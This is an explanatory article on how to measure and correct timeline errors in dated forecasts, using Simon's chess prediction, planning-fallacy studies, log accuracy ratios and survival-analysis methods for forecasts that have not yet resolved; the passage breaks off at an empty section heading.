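# Testing whether a forecaster's timeline errors differ by domain, and when a correction multiplier is justified

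## What does it mean for a forecaster's dates to be wrong by a factor?

A dated forecast is a claim about when something will happen, such as when a railway will reach the coast or when a computer will beat the best human chess player. Often the event happens well after the forecast date. A common response is to work out the factor by which a forecaster missed in the past and multiply the time until their next forecast date by it. For example, a manager might double a programmer's estimate, or an investor might add half again to a founder's predicted time to launch. Whether this helps depends on what kind of error the forecaster makes and how much evidence there is for it.

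In a 1957 talk written with his colleague Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match on 11 May 1997, forty years after the prediction (Hoekenga, *Mind over Machine*). Three years before the match, Simon had already told the magazine Omni that on chess he was "off by a factor of four" and that it would take 40 years (Stewart, 1994, *Herbert A. Simon*).

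### One late forecast and three claims about it

People draw at least three conclusions from a story like this: that the forecast came true late, that Simon's forecasts usually came true late, and that his forecasts about chess in particular came true late.

To show that Simon's forecast was late, a critic needs only the date he made it, the date he predicted and the date the event happened. People can still disagree about whether an event fulfilled the forecast. Crocker (1997), writing on a mailing list a few months after the match, did not count Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, because IBM had built the machine to beat him and it would probably have failed in the preliminary rounds of a real championship. According to Gobet's obituary, *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, Simon liked to point out that 30 years instead of 10 was a rather small error factor. That comparison uses the 30-year delay,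 but the full wait was 40 years, so the error factor is four.

To show that Simon was usually late, the critic also needs his other forecasts, collected by someone who did not pick them for being late. The 1957 talk contained four. Simon told Stewart that the other three, on music, mathematics and psychology, had all come true within the ten years, apart from a quibble over the word "most" in the psychology forecast. By his own count, he was late on one of the four. A stricter judge might disagree about the music. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the original wording, which predicted that critics would accept the computer's music as having "considerable aesthetic value". Simon's evidence in 1994 was that several professional musicians had found recordings he played them aesthetically interesting, which is a weaker standard.

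A forecaster's record can change greatly depending on how the predictions are graded. An admirer of the futurist Ray Kurzweil cited a list of his predictions as 86% accurate, but the blogger Dan Luu checked the list and put the figure at 7%. The choice of which predictions to include can also change the record. Simon's looks worse if it includes another forecast, made in the 1960s and quoted in American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

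The claim that Simon was late about chess in particular needs still more evidence: several forecasts about chess, several about other subjects, and a gap between the two groups that luck would not easily produce. His 1957 talk has only one forecast in each of four fields. If he had been equally likely to be late or on time in each field, there would be a one in four chance that exactly one forecast was late, and whichever field it came from would look like his weak subject.

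Forecasts about computer chess did not all err in the same direction. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admits that after Kasparov won the 1996 match, he told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans, but they needed only one. Computer History Museum's *Endgame* recounts that a panel of experts at a 1984 computing conference could not agree whether a machine would ever beat the top player. Simon, whose forecast was too early, said he had expected a huge increase in effort on computer chess that never came. He called this explanation his alibi, and it had little to do with the difficulty of the game. If he was right, he misjudged how much effort other people would make, a mistake he could have made in any field.

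### The terms

A forecast here is a statement of what the forecaster expects to happen and when. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) uses a wider definition that also covers a technology's performance and rate of diffusion, but timing is what matters here. Lead time is the time from the day someone makes a forecast to the event. The predicted lead time ends on the date the forecast gives, and the actual lead time ends on the day the event happens. Simon's chess forecast had a predicted lead time of ten years and an actual lead time of forty.

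A domain is a class of forecasts, such as those about rockets or software, defined by a stated rule before anyone compares the errors. The rule comes first because someone who has already seen the errors could choose one that groups together the forecasts that ran late.

The terms "base rate" and "reference class" come from the psychology of prediction. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Department of Defense, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished between information a forecaster may have about the case at hand and information about the distribution of outcomes in similar cases. That distribution is the base rate, and the set of similar cases is the reference class. A publisher predicting a new novel's sales, for example, may know its plot and author and also how similar books have sold. Choosing the reference class involves a trade-off. Books by the same author are the closest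 match, but there may be few of them, and the new book's sales could fall outside their range. The class of all hardcover novels is large but very mixed. Simon's chess forecast raises the same difficulty because it belongs with his other forecasts, with other people's forecasts about game-playing programs, and with ten-year technology forecasts in general, and those classes may have quite different records.

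Whether a multiplier can help depends on the last distinction, between systematic error and scatter. Systematic error recurs in the same direction, so it is predictable, while scatter falls on both sides of the right answer. Suppose two forecasters each predict that four different events are 12 months away.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual leads (months) | 17, 18, 18, 19 | 4, 8, 16, 20 |
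| Average miss, early or late | 6 months | 6 months |
| Average miss after multiplying each forecast by 1.5 | 0.5 months | 7 months |

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, both miss by six months on average. The events A forecasts always come later than predicted, and by nearly the same amount, so multiplying A's timelines by 1.5 removes almost all of the error. The events B forecasts come early as often as late, so the same multiplier makes B's forecasts less accurate. The average size of a forecaster's misses is therefore not enough to tell whether a multiplier would help.

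### The planning fallacy

The best-known systematic error in dated forecasts is the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own project to go as planned while knowing that most similar projects have run late. Kahneman and Tversky, who coined the name, blamed what they called an internal approach to prediction, in which the planner thinks through the steps of this project and ignores how long such projects usually take. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and bad weather doesn't stop work. Each mishap is unlikely, but there are many of them, and people are bad at judging the combined chance by intuition. If ten independent mishaps each have a one in ten chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 65%.

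They also doubted that adding an allowance for slippage would fix the problem. Planners who do this rarely add enough, they wrote, because the adjusted figure stays too close to the original one (Hofstadter's law is a joke about the same problem). They recommended asking how long such projects usually last, but admitted that nobody had yet evaluated their procedures systematically.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured prediction errors on a task that mattered to the people doing it. They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were in the final semester of an honours thesis. Each student predicted, as accurately as possible, when they would submit it. They also gave one date assuming everything went as well as it could, and another assuming everything went as badly as it could. The course coordinator recorded the submission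 dates, so the results did not depend on anyone's memory.

The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5 days. Only 10.8% finished by their optimistic date, 29.7% by their best estimate, and 48.7% by their pessimistic date. The averages leave out four students who had not finished when the records stopped two semesters later, so the average delay across all students was almost certainly longer.

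These students were mostly like Forecaster A rather than Forecaster B. The average miss in either direction was 22.6 days and the average lateness was 21.6, so hardly any of the error came from students who finished early. Their dates were also informative, since students who predicted a longer wait tended to take longer (a correlation of .77). But many students finished within five or ten days of their forecast, while a long tail of others ran far over. Multiplying every estimate by 1.64 (55.5 divided by 33.9) would correct the average but make the punctual students' dates too late.

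The students' pessimistic dates averaged 48.6 days, close enough to the actual average of 55.5 that chance could account for the gap. Yet these dates missed by 23.2 days on average, no better than the students' best estimates. The later dates removed most of the bias without making the predictions more accurate. The students chose the dates themselves, so this didn't test a fixed multiplier, but it suggests that a correction's effect on the average may not be enough to judge it by.

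Later studies in the same paper support this explanation. When students thought aloud while predicting, on average 74% of their remarks were about the future, nearly all of them plans, and 7% were about relevant past experience. Telling students to connect past experience with their prediction eliminated the optimistic bias. People who predicted when somebody else would finish gave dates that were too late, so a multiplier learned from people's forecasts of their own work would make these forecasts worse.

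### Why a factor

Long tasks tend to slip by more days than short ones, so raw days are a poor unit for comparing them. The timeline accuracy ratio, which is the actual lead divided by the predicted lead, in principle puts a weekend job and a ten-year project on one scale. Kahneman and Tversky made a similar argument about money. They argued that development projects in different technologies are easier to compare by percentage overrun than by cost, because the overrun reflects how realistic the planning was, and planners everywhere have trouble being realistic.

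Buehler and colleagues' first three studies allow a rough check.

| Task | Predicted (days) | Actual (days) | Days late | Actual divided by predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 21.6 | 1.64 |
| School projects, second study | 5.8 | 10.7 | 4.9 | 1.84 |
| Tasks outside school, second study | 5.0 | 9.2 | 4.2 | 1.84 |
| School projects, third study | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.1 | 1.18 |

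The delays range from about a day to three weeks, a twentyfold range, while the factors vary much less, from 1.2 to 1.8. On average, the factor is also the same for school projects and for jobs such as fixing a bicycle.

The factor is not constant, though. The two sets of school projects had almost the same predicted length but very different delays. One difference between the studies is that students stated their deadlines before making their predictions in the third study and afterwards in the second. Large projects vary more. Buehler and colleagues mention two examples. In 1957, planners expected the Sydney Opera House to be finished early in 1963, but it opened in 1973, a factor of roughly 2.7. The railway to British Columbia was due in 1881 under an 1871 agreement and was finished in 1885, a factor of roughly 1.4.

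A multiplier assumes that lateness grows in proportion to the length of the forecast, an assumption that needs testing in each new dataset. If a permit delays every project by six months, regardless of length, a multiplier fitted to short projects would badly overcorrect the forecasts for long ones.

### Forecasts, targets and promises

The railway date was a condition on which British Columbia joined Canada, not really a forecast. People give dates for several reasons, and records of "failed predictions" tend to mix them. A sincere forecast is the speaker's own best guess. A target is a date a manager sets to make people work faster. The manager may expect to miss it, and may be content if the work still finishes sooner than it otherwise would have. A promise is made to people, such as investors or voters, who reward early dates. Buehler and colleagues note that the backers of large construction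 projects may deliberately understate time and cost to win approval.

The same people can be early or late depending on whether their finish times are compared with a deadline or with their own forecasts. In the second study, 62 students had outside deadlines for their school projects. On average, the work was due in 12.9 days, and they predicted they would finish in 5.9 days but took 11.0. Their average time was therefore 0.85 times the deadline and 1.86 times their forecast.

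Lateness alone doesn't show that a forecaster was insincere. Buehler and colleagues told some of the students in that study that they were checking the accuracy of the predictions, and these students were just as optimistic as the rest. On average, the students were 74% sure of meeting their forecasts for school projects but met 37% of them. Kahneman and Tversky likewise observed that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it.

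The distinction is easily lost in retelling. American Heritage has Simon "promising" his machines for 1985. In the email exchange of Rapaport and Simon (1998), Simon himself called the four forecasts of 1957 a highly successful exercise in futurology and said he would make them again in the same position. He can hardly have been judging them by their dates alone. The National Research Council also prefers to judge a forecast by the decisions it leads to, and by that standard a forecast whose date was wrong by decades might still count as good. But a multiplier can only correct the date, which requires finding out how large a forecaster's error is, whether it differs by domain, and whether knowing it improves the next forecast.

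## How is the error of a dated forecast measured?

The timeline accuracy ratio, or R, is the actual lead divided by the predicted lead, so Simon's chess forecast has an R of 4. An event that takes half the predicted time has an R of 0.5, and one that happens on the predicted day has an R of 1. The scale is lopsided because early events all fall between 0 and 1, while late ones can have any value above 1. Taking the natural logarithm of R makes the scale symmetric around zero. An event that takes twice the predicted time has a log ratio of 0.69, and one that takes half the predicted time has a log ratio of −0.69. Positive values mean the event came late, and negative values mean it came early. Raising e to the power of a log ratio turns it back into a factor.

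### Averaging several ratios

The geometric mean of the ratios between actual and predicted lead times is found by averaging their logarithms and converting the result back to a ratio. Unlike the arithmetic mean, it leads to the same conclusion whichever lead time is divided by the other. Suppose one event takes twice as long as forecast and another takes half as long. Dividing actual by predicted lead time gives 2 and 0.5, whose arithmetic mean is 1.25, so events seem to take 25% longer than predicted. Dividing predicted by actual gives 0.5 and 2, whose arithmetic mean is also 1.25, but now events seem to come sooner than predicted. The logarithms average zero in both cases, so the geometric mean is 1.

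The choice of average also matters with real data. Kitchenham, Pickard and colleagues (2001), in *What accuracy statistics really measure*, used three statistical methods to estimate the effort needed for 81 software projects, and divided each estimate by the actual effort. For one method, the estimates were 38% too high by the arithmetic mean (1.384), exactly right by the median (1.000) and 5% too low by the geometric mean (0.945).

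The arithmetic mean is still useful for estimating total time. If both events in the first example were forecast to take 12 months, they took 24 and 6 months, or 30 in total instead of the planned 24. Someone paying wages by the month needs to know about that extra 25%. The geometric mean is better for finding the factor by which a typical forecast misses.

The right average also depends on what the forecaster meant by the date. Jørgensen, in *Measurement of Software Development Effort Estimation Bias*, imagines a software project whose most likely effort is 162 hours, with a median of 209 and a mean of 236. The three differ because a few runs of the project would take far more effort than the rest. An estimator who knew this could honestly give any of the three figures. Half of the outcomes exceed 209 hours, so the median estimate has a median log ratio of zero. But the most likely figure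 would be too low by a median factor of 1.29 (209 divided by 162), even though the estimator had made no mistake. Jørgensen concludes that there is generally no practical way to measure the bias of "most likely" estimates.

When people name the most likely year for an event, the event will therefore tend to happen later than they predicted. In Jørgensen's example, about 31% of outcomes fall at or below the most likely figure, close to the share of Buehler and colleagues' thesis students who finished by their best estimate. Some of the students may have given their most likely date, but that can't fully explain why so many finished late, because about half of all the students also missed their pessimistic date.

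Morley, Brito and Welling, in *Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio*, give two summaries that separate the size of errors from their direction. They developed them for radiation around the Earth, where the quantities vary by several orders of magnitude. The typical error is the median of the absolute log ratios, converted back to a factor, minus 1. The bias is the median of the signed log ratios, with its size converted in the same way and its sign then restored. Here are both summaries for Forecasters A and B from the earlier example.

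| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| R for each event | 1.42, 1.50, 1.50, 1.58 | 0.33, 0.67, 1.33, 1.67 |
| Typical error | 50% | 58% |
| Bias | 50% late | 6% early |

A's error is all bias, while B has almost no bias. B's misses cancel exactly in months but not quite on the log scale, because the event that took four months instead of twelve is a threefold miss and outweighs the others.

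### Years late and percentage error

The simplest measure is the slip, the number of years between the forecast date and the event. The consequences of a delay often depend on it, but it doesn't account for the length of the forecast. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that one series of validation studies found an average error of +3/−1 years in technology forecasts for events ten years away. Being three years late gives an R of 1.3 on a ten-year forecast but an R of 4 on a one-year forecast.

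Percentage error accounts for the forecast's length, but the result depends on whether the grader divides by the predicted or the actual lead time. The table compares Simon's forecast with the reverse case, an event predicted to happen in forty years that happens in ten.

| Measure | Predicted 10 years, took 40 | Predicted 40 years, took 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | 30 years late | 30 years early |
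| Error as a share of the actual lead | 75% | 300% |
| Error as a share of the predicted lead | 300% | 75% |
| R | 4 | 0.25 |
| Log ratio | 1.39 | −1.39 |

Most published work divides the error by the actual value. The average of these errors, ignoring their signs, is the mean absolute percentage error, which software researchers call the mean magnitude of relative error. With this measure, a forecast that is too short can't be wrong by more than 100%. Someone who predicts one year for an event that takes a century has an error of 99%, while someone who predicts two years for an event that takes six months has an error of 300%. Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation*, shows that choosing between forecasting methods by this average systematically picks those whose predictions are too low. For timelines, that means picking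 the most optimistic forecaster. Tofallis recommends the log of the ratio of the forecast to the actual value instead, and proves that fitting a model by least squares on that scale makes it predict the geometric mean.

A single large error can also dominate the average. Morley and colleagues give the example of six errors of 5, 3, 10, 2, 5 and 120%, which average 24%. Reducing the last error to 30% lowers the average to 9%, although the other five are unchanged.

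The measure caused problems in software engineering, where researchers had used it for years to choose the best estimation method. Kitchenham and colleagues compared it with another popular statistic, the share of estimates within 25% of the actual effort. On their 81 projects, the method with the lowest average error (0.599, against 0.652 and 0.697) also had the smallest share within 25% (31%, against 42% for both of the others). They argued that neither statistic measures accuracy. The average error mostly reflects how widely the ratios of estimated to actual effort spread, and the share within 25% reflects how tightly those ratios cluster in the middle. They recommended plotting all the ratios. A method that always overestimates by the same large factor would have a high average error, but the plot would show that it is easy to correct.

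They also preferred to divide the error by the estimate when predicting new projects, because a manager has only the estimate at that stage. For a late event, this gives the percentage overrun, which equals R minus 1.

*A Simulation Study of the Model Evaluation Criterion MMRE* (2002), a working paper, concluded from simulations that the mean relative error does not select the best model and that 15 to 25 years of findings were unreliable. The journal version, by Foss, Stensrud and colleagues (2003), claims only that the measure does not always select the best model, which casts "some doubt" on earlier comparisons. In *Reliability and Validity in Comparative Studies of Software Prediction Models*, Myrtveit, Stensrud and Shepperd blame the whole research procedure, which typically relied on a single sample of projects and a single accuracy measure.

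The log ratio ignores how long a task is, so a two-day job that takes four days counts as much as a twenty-year programme that takes forty. Whether this is a drawback depends on what the forecasts are for. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) compares three sets of predictions for areas of different sizes. The average percentage error, which also ignores size, ranks them in the opposite order to a measure that gives large areas more weight.

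Papers differ on whether the predicted or the actual value goes on top of the ratio, so readers need to check. Kitchenham and colleagues, Tofallis, and Morley and colleagues all divide the prediction by the actual value, so an event that takes twice as long as forecast has a ratio of 0.5. Jørgensen and *Backtesting forecast accuracy* (2015), which tests whether a set of ratios centres on 1, put the actual value on top, as in R. Inverting the fraction only changes the sign of a log ratio, but an arithmetic mean of ratios, such as the 1.384 above, can't be converted without the original data. The term "relative error" is also ambiguous. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), it means a method's error divided by the error of a simple benchmark method.

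### The start date changes the ratio

Suppose a forecaster predicts that an event will happen in two years, and it happens in four. R, the actual lead divided by the predicted lead, is 2. If the forecaster repeats the same predicted date a year later, the predicted lead is one year and the actual lead is three, so R is 3, even though the slip is still two years. In general, R equals 1 plus the slip divided by the predicted lead, so for a given delay it grows without limit as the predicted date approaches.

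| When the forecaster gives the date | Predicted lead (years) | Actual lead (years) | Slip (years) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years before it | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 years before it | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 year before it | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 months before it | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2 | 9 |

Morley and colleagues point out that percentage errors are only meaningful for quantities with a true zero, which rules out temperatures in Celsius. It also rules out calendar dates, since it isn't useful to say that 2040 is 1% later than 2020. Lead times do have a zero, the day of the forecast, but a forecaster can move it by repeating the same forecast later. The Sydney Opera House's ratio of 2.7 is measured from the 1957 plan. If an official had repeated the plan's 1963 completion date at the start of 1962, that forecast would have had a ratio of about 11.

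A forecaster who kept updating honestly could still be wrong by a constant factor, but only if the due date kept moving. Suppose someone always predicts half the time remaining. With four years to go, they say two. A year later, with three years to go, they say one and a half, which makes the due date six months later. R stays constant as the due date slips. If they had kept the original due date, R would have risen until that date passed.

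This matters for comparing domains. Suppose rocket launches and new drugs both arrive two years late, but launches are usually announced one year ahead and drugs ten years ahead. The launches would have an R of 3 and the drugs an R of 1.2, which would make rocket engineers look like much worse forecasters even though the delays were equal. A grader can compare only forecasts with similar predicted leads, or check whether R falls as the predicted lead grows. If it does, part of the delay is probably a fixed number of months or years. The grader also needs a rule for repeated forecasts, such as counting only the first date given for each event. Otherwise, a company that repeats the same bad date every month adds twelve late forecasts a year to its record, each with a higher ratio than the last.

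### When the forecast is a level

Many forecasts give a level for a fixed date, such as "the best system will score 80% by December". If the score in December is 60%, the forecast was too high, but we still don't know how late it was. We can wait until the score reaches 80%, or we can measure the pace ratio, which is the progress made divided by the progress forecast over the same period. If the score was 40% when the forecast was made a year earlier, it rose by 20 points instead of 40, so the pace ratio is 0.5. If it keeps rising at the same rate, it will reach 80% 24 months after the forecast instead of 12, so R is 2, the inverse of the pace ratio.

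To apply "the same rate", the grader has to assume a growth curve. Here are the results for the same three scores under three common curves.

| Assumed growth | Pace ratio | Months to reach 80% | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of points each month | 0.50 | 24 | 2.0 |
| Same percentage growth each month | 0.58 | 20.5 | 1.7 |
| S-shaped curve that levels off at 100% | 0.45 | 26.5 | 2.2 |

With the same data, the forecaster's error ranges from a factor of 1.7 to 2.2, depending on which curve the grader uses. The gap can be much wider for quantities that grow many times over, such as a young company's revenue. Pace ratios are still useful for detailed scenarios like *AI 2027*, which describe intermediate progress in many quantities, because a grader can use them before the final date arrives. But a grader who reports a pace ratio should also name the curve.

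Past data can help choose a curve for technology costs. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) modelled the cost of each of 53 technologies as falling or rising by its own steady percentage a year, plus random shocks that accumulate. Solar modules have become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980. At that rate, the price takes about 6.6 years to halve, so a forecast that it would halve in five years has an R of 1.3.

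The conversion does not work for other technologies. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, so there is no rate to divide by. Nuclear electricity has become two or three times more expensive, so a forecast that its cost would fall has a negative pace ratio and no meaningful R. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. This is an error in cost and does not mean that nuclear power took three times as long as forecast.

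The same price error also produces a larger timeline error when progress is slower. If a price turns out 10% higher than forecast, the forecast was about a year off for a technology that gets 10% cheaper each year, but nearly five years off for one that gets 2% cheaper. Two domains could therefore have very different timeline errors even if their cost forecasts were equally good.

### "Not before 2030" and "by 2030"

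Suppose someone says in 2020 that an event will not happen before 2030. If it happens in 2027, they were wrong, and their ratio is at most 0.7, because they expected it in 2030 or later. If it happens in 2035, they were right, but we can't calculate a ratio, because they might have expected 2031 or 2060.

A "by 2030" forecast works the other way round. If the event happens in 2035, the ratio is at least 1.5. If it happens in 2023, the forecast is correct, but nobody can tell whether the forecaster expected it that soon. A record of "by" forecasts can therefore show events coming later than expected but never earlier, however good or bad the forecaster is. A grader can record whether each one-sided forecast was right and, if it was wrong, the limit on the ratio.

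All four of Simon's forecasts were of this kind ("within ten years"), so his ratio of 4 for chess is a minimum. If he privately expected a champion in eight years, the ratio should be 5. If one of the other three events came two years after the forecast, it would be counted as on time, even though he might have been far too cautious.

Graders can create the same problem. Kott and Perconti asked experts to assess forecasts of the military technology of 2020, most of them published in the 1990s. A forecast counted as entirely true if the technology was available "in 2020 or earlier". That fairly tests whether the technology arrived, but a forecast got the same score whether the technology appeared in 2003 or 2019.

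### When the forecast is a distribution

A more careful forecaster might give an event a 10% chance of happening within two years, 50% within six and 90% within twenty. When the event happens, the grader records its percentile in that forecast, which is the 50th if it took six years and the 90th if it took twenty.

A single event's percentile is weak evidence of error, but the percentiles of many events can show a pattern. If the forecaster's probabilities are right, the percentiles spread evenly, with about a tenth of the events below the 10th percentile and a tenth above the 90th. If events usually come later than the forecaster expects, the percentiles cluster at the top. If they cluster at both ends, the forecaster was too sure of the dates, and a multiplier won't help. Events that haven't happened yet have no percentile, and leaving them out understates the cluster at the top.

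Two forecasts can have errors of different sizes at the same percentile. A second forecaster could also put the median at six years but be 90% sure of the event within eight. If it happens after eight years, it falls at the 90th percentile, just as a twenty-year wait does for the first forecaster. Measured from the median, R is 1.3 for the second forecaster and 3.3 for the first. A grader should record both the percentile and R, using the median as the predicted date because it suits the median log ratio.

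Even a single date may be one percentile of an unstated distribution. Students in a study by Buehler and colleagues were on average 74% sure of finishing their school projects by the dates they forecast, so those dates were closer to their 74th percentile than to their median. Their medians must have been earlier, and ratios calculated from them would be higher than those calculated from the stated dates.

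### Hit rates and Brier scores

A hit rate is the share of forecasts that came true within some margin. Kott and Perconti describe a 2013 study by Fye and coworkers that counted a technology forecast as successful if the actual lead was within 30% of the predicted lead. For a ten-year forecast, that means the event came between year seven and year thirteen, or an R from 0.7 to 1.3. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and 14% of longer ones. These figures suggest that long forecasts are less reliable even relative to their length. But they don't show whether the events in the failed forecasts came early, late or not at all, so a forecaster with a 14% hit rate might need a multiplier of 2, a multiplier of 0.5 or none.

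Hit rates also treat small and large misses alike. Kitchenham and colleagues note that with a 25% margin, a method that is always off by 26% scores no better than one that is always off by 260%. Weather forecasts have a similar problem with location. A verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, describes a model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots. Its forecast scores poorly on most standard measures, though it might be valuable.

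The Brier score, the usual measure for probabilities, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a drug will win approval by the end of the year, and it doesn't. The score is 0.8 squared, or 0.64. If the forecaster gives a 20% chance and the drug does win approval, the difference is −0.8 and the score is also 0.64. The first forecast expected approval too soon and the second too late, but the score doesn't show this because squaring removes the sign.

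Averaging the differences without squaring them preserves the direction of the error, as long as every question asks whether something will happen by a date. If some ask whether it will still not have happened by that date, their signs are reversed and the errors cancel out. Even when all the questions are worded the same way, the average is in units of probability. It is the same whether the drug wins approval in the first week of January or ten years later, so it can't provide a multiplier.

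## How should predictions that have not come true yet be counted?

Someone grading Herbert Simon's 1957 forecasts in 1990 could not have given the chess forecast a ratio, because no computer had beaten the world champion yet. Leaving it out would have removed the forecast that had gone most wrong and kept only the three that, by Simon's own count, came true on time.

Counting only the forecasts that have come true leaves out the events that take longest, so it understates how late events tend to be. Suppose a forecaster predicts that each of six events is 4 years away, and they actually take 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 years. After 4 years, two events have happened, and the geometric mean of their ratios of actual to predicted time is 0.87, which makes the forecaster seem too cautious. After 8 years, four have happened, with ratios of 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 2 and a geometric mean of 1.22. Once all six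 have happened, the geometric mean is 1.80.

Epidemiologists have the same problem early in an outbreak, when infected people with long incubation periods have not fallen ill yet. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* estimates the incubation period of COVID-19 from cases in Wuhan up to 20 January 2020. The estimated average was 3.49 days from the observed cases alone and 4.69 days after correcting for people who had not yet fallen ill.

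The bias can even reverse the apparent direction of an error. Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* looked at 41 questions on the forecasting website Metaculus about when something would happen in AI. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than predicted, so AI seemed to be moving faster than the forecasters expected. Dillon then checked the open questions. Forecasters had given 11 of the 41 events at least a 25% chance of happening by then. Even using the low end of the probability ranges Dillon reports, between five and six of those 11 should have happened, but only four had. This is weak evidence that the forecasts were too early. One of the events still listed as open may already have happened, so graders should check open forecasts themselves.

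### Censored forecasts

In 1990, Simon's chess forecast was censored, meaning that a grader knew only a minimum for its actual lead. That minimum was 33 years, so the ratio was at least 3.3. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics for censored data. Medical researchers use it because some patients are still alive when a study ends. For a forecast, "survival" means that the event has not happened yet. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the basic methods using cancer studies.

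A grader may also know only a maximum, as with Kott and Perconti's "in 2020 or earlier". Clark and colleagues call this left censoring.

A simple way to include the two open events in the example is to treat them as if they happened on the day of grading. Each then has a ratio of 2, and the geometric mean rises from 1.22 to 1.44. This is closer to 1.80 but still a minimum, because both events will take longer.

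### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses open forecasts without guessing when their events will happen. It gives the chance that an event is still outstanding after each length of wait. Whenever an event happens, the grader multiplies the previous chance by the share of outstanding events that remain.

| Years since the forecast | Outstanding just before | Happened | Share remaining | Chance of a longer wait |
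|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 67% |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 50% |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 33% |

The chance of a longer wait falls to 50% at 6 years, so the estimated median wait is 6 years and the ratio is 1.5. The two open events matter because they count as outstanding in every row. The answer would be the same whether they went on to take 9 years or 900. (With all six waits known, the usual median is halfway between 6 and 8 years, which gives a ratio of 1.75.)

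The forecaster made all six forecasts on the same day, so the table is just a count of the events that remain. The method is more useful when forecasts have different ages. Suppose the forecaster made one of the two open forecasts three years after the others, so it is only 5 years old at grading. It counts as outstanding in the first two rows and then drops out. That leaves three events outstanding instead of four just before year 6, and the final figure falls from 33% to 22%.

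The estimate assumes that forecasts that drop out have the same prospects as those that stay in. This is reasonable if they drop out only because they are recent, but not if the forecaster has become more or less optimistic over the years. The estimate also assumes that the events are independent, which is doubtful if one funding cut could delay them all. The median cannot be estimated if more than half the events are still outstanding at the end of the curve.

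When forecasts predict different lead times, a grader can do the same calculation with the ratio of actual to predicted time. A ten-year forecast that has been open for five years enters as "at least 0.5". But among open forecasts of the same age, long ones are cut off at lower ratios than short ones, which biases the result if long forecasts also miss by different factors.

### A constant chance of arrival

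A simpler model gives every outstanding event the same chance of happening each year, however long it has already taken. Engineers testing equipment often estimate the average time between failures by dividing the total test time by the number of failures, as *Practical Bayesian Analysis for Failure Time Data Best Practice* describes. In the example, the six waits up to year 8 total 37 years (3 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 8 + 8) and four events happened, so the estimated average wait is 37 / 4 = 9.25 years. Leaving out the open forecasts would have given 21 / 4 = 5.25 years.

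If the chance of an event stays constant over time, the median time is the average time multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. This gives a median of 6.4 years and a ratio of 1.6. Because there are only four events, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is wide, from about 0.6 to 5.9.

AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* applied the Kaplan-Meier estimate to conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. The curve was close to what a constant chance of resolution would produce. AI Impacts fitted a half-life of 117 years, meaning that half the conjectures would still be unresolved after that time. A constant chance is less plausible for a construction project such as a bridge, which has almost no chance of opening in its first month of work and a good chance once it is nearly finished.

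### A model with a multiplier for each domain

The accelerated failure time model can compare domains directly. It assumes that each factor in the model stretches or shrinks waits by a constant proportion. For a forecaster who predicts both rockets and software, it could be written like this:

ln(actual lead) = ln(predicted lead) + *a* + *b* × (1 for software, 0 for rockets) + scatter

Subtracting ln(predicted lead) from both sides leaves the log ratio on the left. The typical ratio is therefore eᵃ for rockets and eᵃ × eᵇ for software. If eᵃ is 1.5 and eᵇ is 1.4, the typical ratio is 1.5 for rockets and 2.1 for software.

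*Survival Analysis Part II* (Bradburn, Clark and colleagues, 2003) applies the model to a lung cancer trial that compared radiotherapy alone with radiotherapy plus chemotherapy. Adding chemotherapy multiplied the time until the cancer returned by 1.91 (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 3.01). The predicted median time was about 16 months with chemotherapy and 8 without.

Fitting the model means finding the values that make the record most probable. For an event that has happened, the calculation uses the probability of its actual lead. For one that hasn't, it uses the probability of a wait longer than the wait so far. The grader usually has to choose a distribution for the scatter. If the log ratios follow a bell curve, the six-event record gives a typical ratio of 1.62. The choice matters most when many forecasts are open, because estimates of the long waits not yet observed then depend mainly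 on the assumed distribution.

The equation above also assumes that lateness grows in proportion to the length of the forecast. A grader can test this by giving ln(predicted lead) a coefficient and estimating it along with the other parameters. A coefficient below 1 means that longer forecasts miss by smaller factors.

### Forecasts that are not due yet

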